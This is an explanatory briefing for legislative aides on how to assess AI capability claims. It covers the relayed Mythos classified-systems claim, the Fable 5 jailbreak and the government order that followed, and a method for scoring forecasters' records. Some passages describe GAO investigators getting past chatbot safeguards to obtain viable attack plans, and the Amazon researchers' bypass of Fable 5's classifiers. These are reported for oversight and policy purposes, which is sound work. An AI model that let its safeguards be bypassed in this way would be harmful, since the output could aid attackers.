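In June 2026, news outlets reported that Anthropic's Mythos had broken into nearly all of the NSA's classified systems. The claim came from one sentence by Senator Mark Warner, who said at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June that "this tool" had broken into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". Warner said General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, had told him this.

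Warner is vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, so he could well have heard it from Rudd. But he was speaking at a hearing on another subject. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, from a trade association and three policy institutes. None came from the NSA or Anthropic, so none could speak for either.

Ten days later the claim was spreading quickly. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* noted that no government agency had publicly confirmed it. The article said both that the model had cracked almost all US classified systems and that it had cracked nearly every one it was tested on. If the test covered a dozen systems out of thousands, only the second could be true.

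On 22 June a Russian report, Lenta.ru's *Супермодель ИИ взломала почти все секретные системы Агентства нацбезопасности США* (2026), claimed in its headline that an AI "supermodel" had hacked almost all the NSA's secret systems. It credited *The Economist*, which had cited Warner. Warner had said "our" classified systems, apparently meaning the government's. His informant ran the NSA, which became the target in the retelling.

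TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* (2026) has the same mix-up, and its headline continues "that would explain the ban". The ban was a government order, issued the day after Warner spoke, that Anthropic keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But according to IBTimes UK, allies kept their access to the earlier Mythos Preview. If the test used that version, its result would poorly explain an order that left it available.

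The Associated Press (AP) published the fullest account of the test on 23 June, in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). A US official who asked not to be named confirmed that a test had taken place but described a weaker result.

| Part | Warner's sentence | The AP's unnamed official |
|---|---|---|
| System | "This tool" | Anthropic's Mythos model, version not given |
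| Task | Break into classified systems | Find vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems |
| Conditions | Nothing | A testing exercise with US intelligence agencies, through Anthropic's Project Glasswing |
| Comparison | "Not in weeks" | Nothing |
| Result | Broke into "almost all" within hours | Found "certain vulnerabilities" within hours |
| Conclusion | Nothing | This does not mean the model could exploit them in that time |

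Finding a flaw and using it to break in are separate tasks, as Claude Opus 4.6's results in the Firefox test showed. The two accounts may still be compatible. The official didn't rule out that the model exploited the flaws later, and Rudd may have spoken imprecisely, or Warner may have condensed what he heard.

The wording kept changing after the AP's story. On 24 June, Constantin (2026) warned in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that a more dramatic version had been "travelling faster than the facts". But Constantin also wrote that there was no claim that any real system was compromised, although Warner had made that claim. Constantin called the test a "red-team exercise", a term that the AP's story did not use.

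A day later, The Express Tribune ran a Reuters report on the AP's story as *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026). The headline was accurate, but the line beneath it began "NSA chief says Mythos 'broke into almost all of our classified systems'". This presented the words as Rudd's own statement, when a senator had attributed them to him.

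The dramatic claim spread without a public first-hand account. Warner was repeating what someone had told him, and the AP doesn't say whether its official took part in the test or saw the results. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to the AP. "Mythos hacked the NSA" goes further than either account supports. An aide could instead tell a member that a senator says the NSA's head told him Mythos broke into almost all of the classified systems, and that an unnamed official confirms a test in which Mythos quickly found flaws.

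### Evidence that does not come from a company

Congress has its own investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In spring 2026, they posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to test whether the chatbots would help someone plan an attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that all four produced feasible information for planning one, each in under 12 hours.

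The chatbots' safeguards reacted in every case, for instance by refusing a request or suspending an account, but the investigators got round them with common techniques. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were viable. The information was not new, but the chatbots assembled it into a plan within hours, and GAO thought this would otherwise have taken weeks or months.

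Short summaries of these findings can easily mislead in either direction. "AI safeguards don't work" omits that the safeguards were triggered every time and that the investigators had to find ways round them, and "It was all on the internet anyway" omits the time saved. ABC News' 12-word headline, *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), includes the test, the safeguards and the result.

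Developers often test a model with its safeguards removed, whereas GAO tested products that the public can buy, so its findings are better evidence of what a determined customer can get. They don't show whether Amodei's forecast is right, because none of the plans involved biological weapons. They also can't be used to rank the four companies, because GAO identified the products in its results only as Platforms A to D and the planned attacks differed. GAO also warned that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

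### Questions for a witness

An aide can send these questions to the witness before the hearing, so the witness can bring the figures, and submit any unanswered ones in writing afterwards.

1. Which version of which model did the testers use, and were its safeguards on?
2. What did the model finish? If it found a flaw, did it also exploit it, and did anyone check?
3. What is your percentage a share of, and how did you count it?
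4. How well would the same people have done with a search engine, or with last year's model?
5. Did you see the results yourself? If not, who told you, and had that person seen them?
6. What have you published, and who outside your organisation has checked the rest? Will you show it to members or cleared staff in private?
7. What has to happen for your forecast to come true, and by what date? What result would persuade you that it was wrong?
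8. If you are telling us that a model can't do something, how hard did the testers try to make it succeed? When should we ask you again?
9. Did you leave any conditions in your written statement out of your summary today? Have you corrected anything since you submitted it?
10. What do you want us to do because of this claim, and would you still want it if a weaker version of the claim were true?

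## When a government acts on a relayed claim: the order against Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the Trump administration acted within about a day of hearing that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. By most accounts the news came from Amazon's chief executive. Every customer in the world lost access to two models because of the order that followed.

### From a test at Amazon to an order

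On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5, the public form, runs with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for risky requests on subjects such as hacking and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and reported a way to bypass some of this protection.

Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a White House call about another subject, and officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

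At 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

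Much of this story depends on anonymous sources who disagree with one another. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) collects several of their accounts, and *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes others.

| Statement | Reported by | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak on 11 June | Herrera and Nolan | Two unnamed people familiar with Amazon |
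| Jassy spoke to officials on 12 June, about advanced models in general | *Financial Times*, quoted by thezvi | Unnamed people |
| The government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model | Politico, cited by Nolan | An unnamed person |
| At least five other companies also called officials | Axios | Unnamed people |
| Officials spent hours early on 12 June asking Anthropic to withdraw the model | Axios | An unnamed official |
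| Anthropic had no warning before the 90-minute deadline | Herrera and Nolan | An unnamed person familiar with Anthropic |
| Lutnick meant the order to take the model offline for everyone | *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by thezvi | Unnamed people familiar with a phone call |

The letter is better documented because two news agencies saw copies, but their reports give different impressions of it. According to News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's story, Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. The Reuters story, published in the Miami Herald as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reported that he cited the risk that military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia could use the models. Both reports can be right if the letter named a danger without giving evidence that these models posed it.

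### Four versions of the jailbreak

Outsiders know Amazon's report mainly through Katie Moussouris, a security expert who described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The administration's side comes partly from an unnamed official in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and partly from a post on X by David Sacks, a White House adviser, which Tom's Hardware covered in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Anthropic gave its first account on the night of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

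| Part | Amazon's report, second-hand | Official, 12 June | Sacks, 13 June | Anthropic, 12 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Fable 5, with Mythos and Opus also tested | "Mythos" | Fable 5, built on Mythos | Fable 5 |
| Task | Security work on code with known or planted flaws | Nothing | Nothing | Find and fix software flaws |
| Conditions | Several manual steps by the researchers | Nothing | A test by a trusted partner | One specific technique |
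| Comparison | Two other Claude models | Nothing | Nothing | GPT-5.5 and other public models |
| Result | Fable 5 did work it had first refused | A company claimed a jailbreak | A way past the barrier to Mythos's hacking abilities | A few minor, previously known flaws |
| Conclusion | Users could get information useful in an attack | Keep the model locked down until government systems are hardened | Fix the model or withdraw it | No grounds for a recall |

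Amazon had got past the safeguards on Fable 5, but the official described a jailbreak of Mythos, which sounds as if someone had broken into the restricted model. The slip is understandable because the two systems share an underlying model.

Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gave the strongest version of the claim, reporting that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that "opened the full cyber abilities" of the more advanced model. Fox Business may have had its own source. But Axios had reported only that five other companies called officials, which they could have done after hearing about Amazon's finding. If the claim changed in retelling so that those five companies were said to have found the workaround too, it made one company's test look like six.

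Anthropic's 12 June statement was also incomplete, because it doesn't mention any exploit code. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, adds that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. This code matters to anyone judging the danger, even if weaker models can write it too.

Accounts of the government's role before the launch also vary. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified officials of the release and that they had not objected. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved it. Someone defending Anthropic would naturally prefer the Reuters version, but officials can decline to object to a release without approving it.

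### Narrow, minor and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Sacks replied that a bypass enabling someone to operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. "Narrow" describes how many kinds of request a jailbreak unlocks, while Sacks was concerned with how harmful the unlocked ability might be. A jailbreak that worked for only one task could still be serious if that task were disabling a power grid.

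On 30 June Anthropic set out three grades of jailbreak, which depend on how it tunes its classifiers. The classifiers block requests that are clearly dangerous and those that could serve either attack or defence. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, called the safety margin, so that fewer dangerous ones slip through. A minor jailbreak lets a user make requests in that margin, or sometimes a little beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them.

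By these definitions, Anthropic now considered Amazon's finding minor, a grade below narrow harmful. An official who had read only the first statement, which used the word "narrow", could reasonably have graded the finding higher.

The meaning of "universal" also varies. In Anthropic's statement, it meant unlocking a wide range of hacking abilities. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses it for a technique that works on many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. It would grade a jailbreak that unlocked all hacking but no biology below one that unlocked both.

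People disagreed about whether this was a jailbreak. Moussouris wrote that it was "not a guardrail bypass", because the model had done ordinary defensive work, while Anthropic later acknowledged a method of bypassing the safeguards. The safety margin reconciles these accounts, because Fable 5 had refused the work as a precaution. Getting the model to do it did bypass a safeguard, but the work could still be routine, since a precautionary refusal does not show that a task is dangerous.

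Another claim added to the confusion that week. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after the launch and that Anthropic denied it was a real one.

### What independent experts knew

Moussouris sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department and helped renegotiate an international agreement on export controls. She concluded that the report should never have led to an order. But Anthropic chose her and gave her the report, and she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. She told *The Atlantic*, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic was not paying her.

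More than 80 security executives and experts also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* summarises their argument that other commercial and open models could reproduce the reported results, and that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Their experience with such models deserves weight, but Moussouris noted that her colleagues had not read the paper, so their signatures don't confirm her reading of it.

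Anthropic's own tests supported the experts. The company reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models it tested could write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. On this evidence, Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

The comparison doesn't show how much more the technique could have yielded, because weak models can find easy flaws too. The blogger thezvi thought the order absurd, but he put the objection fairly when he said that if a bear escapes from its cage and eats only two flowers, the worrying part is that it escaped. He also proposed a test on real, unpatched software in which Mythos had built an exploit that weaker models could not. One group would attack it with Fable 5 and the technique, without knowing where the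 flaw was, and others would use GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8. If the Fable 5 group did no better, the bypass would have given no advantage on the kind of task that worried officials.

Anthropic said on 30 June that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. The comparison it published to support this covers only the flaws listed in Amazon's report.

### Why officials believed the stronger version

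Anthropic's earlier statements had prepared officials to see a hole in Fable 5's safeguards as access to a dangerous ability. In April, the company held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. In June, it told the public that Fable 5 used a model of the same class and that its safeguards were "robust enough for a general release". Someone who accepted both statements would think that only the safeguards kept the public from using a dangerous ability.

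The launch post contained the facts needed to resist this inference, but the phrase "safe for general use" in its first sentence was much easier to remember. Anthropic warned that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible. An outside contest had produced none in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. CNAS, drawing on the system card, adds that the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. These facts should have made a report like Amazon's unsurprising, but they also made it reasonable to worry about a worse jailbreak.

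Sacks used Anthropic's warnings against it, writing that the company had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon and was now putting a consumer product ahead of safety. He had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering the previous October, but this inconsistency doesn't make him wrong about the bypass.

Anthropic and the administration also had little trust left in each other. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the administration had told federal agencies to stop using them. Sacks denied that this dispute had anything to do with the order. Senator Mark Warner, who favours closer scrutiny of AI, said the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised doubts about its motives. Neither offered evidence that settles the question.

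Officials were separately worried about who could use Mythos. According to the *Washington Post*, the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. The paper also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, part of the government already wanted to act when Amazon's finding arrived. Gizmodo pointed out that the *Post*'s story relied on anonymous sources and that the paper's owner, Jeff Bezos, is Amazon's executive chairman.

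Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Its sources didn't explain the evidence, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter in their talks about the jailbreak. According to thezvi, The Verge later traced the story to confusion with a brief incident weeks earlier. Warner's remark about Mythos and classified systems came on 11 June, the same day as Jassy's reported call, though no published account shows that it influenced the order.

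### How the order ended

The talks had stalled by 16 June. Ten days later, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved users. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick's letter cited "significant progress", but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that nobody had explained how Anthropic had resolved the concerns about jailbreaking. The letter released the version with fewer safeguards, while Fable 5, the subject of Amazon's finding, stayed offline. That makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the model.

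On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Cyber Security News (2026), his letter relied on Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, work with the government on future releases and disclose malicious use. The department kept the right to bring the controls back.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The figure covers only that technique and does not mean that Fable 5 blocks 99% of all jailbreaks. An attacker can also try more than once. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each was independent, someone making 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). Anthropic responds that the few responses that get through may contain information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

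Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the reported behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was too pessimistic about whether the behaviour could be blocked, but she was right that trying would make the model worse, since Anthropic says the new classifier stops more harmless requests during routine programming.

Anthropic also wrote that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If this summary is accurate, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards that were in place when it issued the order. But Anthropic's account includes no scores or description of the tests, so a careful writer would attribute the phrase to the company. Even if the summary is accurate, the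 phrase describes the safeguards as a whole and could be true of a system with one serious gap.

The reversal doesn't show which side was right about the original finding. Lutnick referred to the risks the models "now" presented, after the new classifier and the commitments, so it's unclear how risky he thought they were on 12 June.

### A scale for severity

Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to grade jailbreaks. An early draft from Anthropic proposes a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the scores to find its level:

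- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- For how many different tasks does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone find or obtain the technique?

A finding that scores zero on the first question is rated CJS-0, and the process ends. By Anthropic's account of the evidence, Amazon's finding would get that rating, however easy the technique was to use. Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it, so an especially dangerous result can still be rated higher even if the technique is narrow.

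Under the first question, severity depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have been serious, on the draft's assumption that no other tool could have found it. The same discovery would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. An old grade can exaggerate the present danger, so anyone quoting one should give its date and the tools it was measured against.

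CNAS proposes similar questions, and also asks whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or throughout a long autonomous task. It would have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry. That would fix a weakness in any scale that companies apply to themselves, because the most important score depends on the comparison used, and a developer has an interest in choosing one that produces a score of zero.

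People who find jailbreaks also need a way to report them. Anthropic has opened a channel where anyone can report a suspected jailbreak of Fable 5 that enables hacking, without signing a confidentiality agreement. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* praises the channel's openness but points out that it excludes other dangers, such as biological weapons, and that most AI companies leave jailbreaks out of their disclosure programmes entirely.

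### Whether a written comparison would have helped

Axios' sources say that Amazon shared its report with officials, and Anthropic told them on 12 June that other models could do the same things. Anthropic's comparison did not persuade them, perhaps because the company had the most to lose.

A one-page summary from Amazon or CAISI would have been harder to dismiss. Either organization could have named the model, described the flaws and the manual work involved, and compared Fable 5's results with those of weaker models. According to Moussouris, the researchers had also tested Opus, so Amazon already had some of the material. CAISI could have repeated the test on other companies' models, and either organization could have stated that nobody had yet tried the technique on harder targets.

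Such a page might not have prevented the order. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell below the bar Mythos had set. By that reasoning, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 can find the same easy flaws, because the fear is about what the stronger model could do next. The page would more likely have limited the order's scope. It would have shown that the finding concerned Fable 5's filters, which was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders. It would also have given both sides a specific experiment to run instead of an argument about the word "narrow".

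There is a good case for acting before that experiment is finished. The public already had the model, its developer had called the underlying abilities dangerous, and the officials couldn't quickly check Anthropic's reassurance. An outage is easier to reverse than a successful attack on a bank or a power grid. If a serious bypass would do 50 times as much harm as a few days offline, a pause is worthwhile when the chance that the bypass is serious exceeds 1 in 50. On the Friday afternoon, few officials could have been confident that the chance was lower. Even thezvi thought that the government needs the power to demand a takedown and deserves some deference in an emergency, and that Anthropic should have withdrawn Fable 5 while it argued.

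Anthropic objected that the same standard would halt nearly every new model, because every model has narrow jailbreaks. This is a strong argument against the rule. If testers can find a minor jailbreak in any model, a report of one is little evidence of a serious one, and a government that acts on every report will have to act constantly. The argument is weaker against a short pause while someone checks a particular report. Moussouris published her assessment within days, and testing the same flaws on eight other models does not take long, so the case for speed supports taking Fable 5 offline that weekend much more than it supports keeping it offline until July.

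## Deciding whether claims run too high or too low, and why

On the Friday of the Fable 5 order, officials had no time to test Anthropic's reassurance, so they had to decide how far to trust the company. People usually base such trust on the few claims they happen to remember. A dated list of a speaker's past claims is a better basis, and an aide can compile a short one in a day or two.

### Scoring a speaker's record

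1. Choose a speaker, a period and a type of source, such as all of an executive's essays and testimony from 2024 and 2025. List every capability claim in them, or a random sample if there are too many.
2. Copy each claim with its date, conditions and deadline before looking up what happened.
3. Score whether the evidence available on that date supported the claim.
4. Score whether the claim held up and, if it didn't, whether it was too high or too low. A second person should do this if possible.
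5. Keep the two scores in separate columns and don't combine them.

The order matters because people who know how something turned out tend to forget how uncertain it was. Archived copies matter too, since companies edit their pages. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) includes a quotation and an archived source with each news item, and links some items to numbered forecasts, such as one about superhuman coding in 2027. Anyone using a ready-made list like this still needs to know how its owner chose the forecasts.

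*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) defines AI hype as claims that lack proper empirical or theoretical support. A claim can meet this definition and still come true.

Forecasts that give a probability need a different method, because a single outcome can't show that "30%" was wrong. The usual measure is the Brier score, where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

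Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. If three out of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave all ten a 30% chance scores 0.21, one who gave them all 50% scores 0.25, and one who was certain that none would happen scores 0.30.

A short track record is weak evidence either way. Someone whose claims hold up half the time has about a 19% chance of getting at least four out of five right. The direction of a group's errors can also change. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compares American firms' predictions of their own AI use with what they later reported to the Census Bureau between 2023 and 2026. Adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to their predictions.

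### When support and outcome come apart

| Claim | Supported when made? | Did it hold up? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model found a serious attack on the HAWK signature scheme (Anthropic, July 2026) | Yes | Yes |
| METR's time horizon doubles every seven months (early 2025, extended to late 2026) | Yes | No, far too low |
| People might use GPT-2 to deceive others on a large scale (OpenAI, February 2019) | Partly | No sign of it in nine months |
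| OpenAI's models reach the Critical cyber threshold (eWeek, August 2026) | No | Yes, for one model, a month later |
| AI progress is slowing (commentators, August 2025) | Mostly not | No |
| Self-driving is almost a solved problem (Elon Musk, 2015) | No | No |

HAWK is a digital signature method meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review, though nobody had deployed it. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. Halving the strength is a much bigger change than it sounds because cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, so a key that should take 2^128 steps to break would take only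 2^64.

This was a strong claim, and outsiders could check it, because a cryptographer can work through an attack on a public scheme without trusting whoever found it. HAWK's designers had a strong reason to look for a mistake, and according to PostQuantum.com, they withdrew the scheme the next day. Outsiders can't as easily check how much the human researcher contributed. That part of the claim deserves more caution, because Anthropic's staff had earlier given the same model too much credit for research.

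A well-supported claim can also turn out too low. In early 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour, and it was doubling every seven months according to METR's published trend. At that rate, the leading models would have reached about eight hours by November 2026, after three doublings in 21 months. They had instead reached about a working week, roughly five times as long. METR changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough, but the new tasks can hardly explain a gap this large.

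OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 in February 2019 needs more than one score. GPT-2 was a language model that wrote unusually coherent text for its time. OpenAI published only a small version because it worried that people would use the full one for fake news articles, impersonation and spam, and said it was not sure this was the right decision. Many retellings shortened this to "too dangerous to release", which presented a precaution as a finding.

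The claim that GPT-2 wrote convincing text was well supported and held up. The fear of large-scale deception rested on reasoning about what people might do, since nobody had yet misused the model. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November 2019, reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People still cite GPT-2 as the first false alarm about a language model. That criticism is fair to make of the headlines but harsh on OpenAI, which had called the delay an experiment. The lack of strong evidence of misuse during those nine months also proves little, because hardly anyone had the full model for most of that time.

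Commentators made the opposite mistake with GPT-5. When it came out in August 2025, many users found it a smaller step than they had expected, and commentators took this as a sign that progress was running out. Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker* whether AI might not get much better than it already was. David Sacks posted that predictions of a rapid take-off to superhuman AI had been wrong.

The disappointment was real, but it was weak evidence about the pace of progress. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out less than six months apart, the time horizon had doubled about every four and a half months, faster than METR's trend. Users were comparing GPT-5 with their hopes for it, or with other models only a few months old. Sacks's observation that the leading models performed at similar levels was better supported, but similar scores in one summer couldn't show whether AI would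 later speed up its own development.

A speaker's record can show that most of their errors are in the same direction, but not why. People often disagree about the cause even when they agree about the errors.

### Exaggerating to sell or to shape the rules

A company that calls its model almost too powerful to release makes itself look ahead of its rivals. It also gives legislators a reason to let only a few careful firms build such models. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it.

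Critics see commercial motives behind claims about AI. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) argues that three years of bold claims supplied the rationale for a boom in capital spending. In the subtitle of *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) points out that big US companies are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial edge. Those Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, and in July Masnick (2026) wrote that the company claimed to oppose a ban on such models while wanting to ban everything that makes them good.

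Anthropic has also drafted a bill. By late October, the bill had leaked and the company had filed the papers for its share sale. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law.

When Dario Amodei called on 12 September for leading companies to slow down, Elon Musk agreed within hours and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps. *Global Times*' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) called this a way for the companies to keep their hold on the market, and observed that they were still adding computing power and preparing share sales. *Global Times* is a Chinese state newspaper, so it had its own reason to present American warnings as a trick.

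This shows that companies could gain from exaggerating. To show that they do exaggerate, a critic would need public claims that go beyond the company's internal documents, or claims that get stronger before a share sale or a vote and weaken afterwards. Rules that burden rivals and spare the company proposing them would also count. Some executives' statements meet the first test, including Kevin Weil's post about the Erdős problems.

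The timing of AI labs' warnings is weaker evidence than it looks that Chinese competition prompted them. OpenAI publicly raised concerns about GPT-2 in 2019, and Amodei warned senators about biological weapons in 2023, at a hearing where Stuart Russell said Chinese models were poor copies. Competition from China can't have prompted those warnings, though it may have made later ones more convenient.

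### Playing down danger to keep releasing

A company that admits its model has crossed a capability threshold may have to add safeguards, delay a launch or face new rules. It therefore has reason to test less rigorously, set thresholds high and settle doubtful cases in its own favour. Officials who want investment, or an advantage over China, also have reason to accept the company's conclusion.

Investors and smaller firms can share this interest. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reported that founders and venture capitalists at a San Francisco technology festival in October 2026 were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach. They may sincerely think that regulation does more harm than good. But a journalist who discounts Anthropic's warnings because of its share sale should equally discount reassurance from people who invest in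 start-ups.

If this explanation is right, outside testers should get better performance from a model than its developer did, and thresholds should become looser as models approach them. METR once got a much higher score from an older Anthropic model than Anthropic did, which is some evidence for the first prediction if the two scores are comparable. Other cases count against the explanation. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview even though no threshold required it to, and OpenAI itself reported that GPT-6 Astra had crossed the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

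A company can exaggerate AI capabilities to investors and play down their dangers to regulators in the same month. An aide who averages all the company's statements could find no bias, so it's worth recording the audience for each claim and scoring the claims made to each audience separately.

### Insiders who mean what they say

The most charitable explanation is that people inside AI companies report what they see, and outsiders doubt them because they haven't seen it. Outsiders mostly know AI from everyday use, while insiders watch each new model overtake the last. The Axios column *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described AI as underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory. Someone who sees only the daily use could easily mistake an honest forecast for a sales pitch.

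The best evidence on this gap comes from Anthropic. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic staff and American adults mostly the same questions in August 2026. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. But the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their work also expected higher unemployment.

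The two polls used different methods, according to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. The 10,980 adults came from an opt-in online panel, and the pollsters weighted their answers to match the population. The 1,334 staff answered an internal poll, which Anthropic did not weight.

Between 12% and 21% of adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysis left them out. If the Nobel question was typical, only about 31% to 34% of all the adults asked said yes to it. Staff could skip questions but couldn't answer "don't know". When the pollsters repeated the survey in September, the 39% had risen to 44%, so the public's view was moving fairly quickly.

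Anthropic has an interest in these results, because investors would like to hear that nine in ten of its staff expect such discoveries. However, an employee answering an internal poll has less reason to boast than an executive speaking in public. A more serious problem is that people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic. The company could measure how much the job itself changes people's expectations by surveying recruits on their first day and again a year later.

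The gap extends beyond one company. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that AI experts expected generative AI to assist with 80% of US work hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%.

Sincere people can still be wrong, even about their own work. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the misjudgement is still a useful warning. Lobentanzer (2026) reviewed controlled trials and found systematic gaps between the productivity gains people expected from AI agents and the gains they got.

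In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. METR thinks its staff may have had the earlier findings in mind, and it suspects the highest estimates are overstated. The staff's low answers fit the certainty trough, since the people who measure the effect doubted it most.

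The best way to find out whether insiders know something outsiders don't is to give outsiders the same access. Anthropic gave METR much of that access in October 2026, and METR reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

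Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace by about 1.7. One way to reach that figure is to give AI 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

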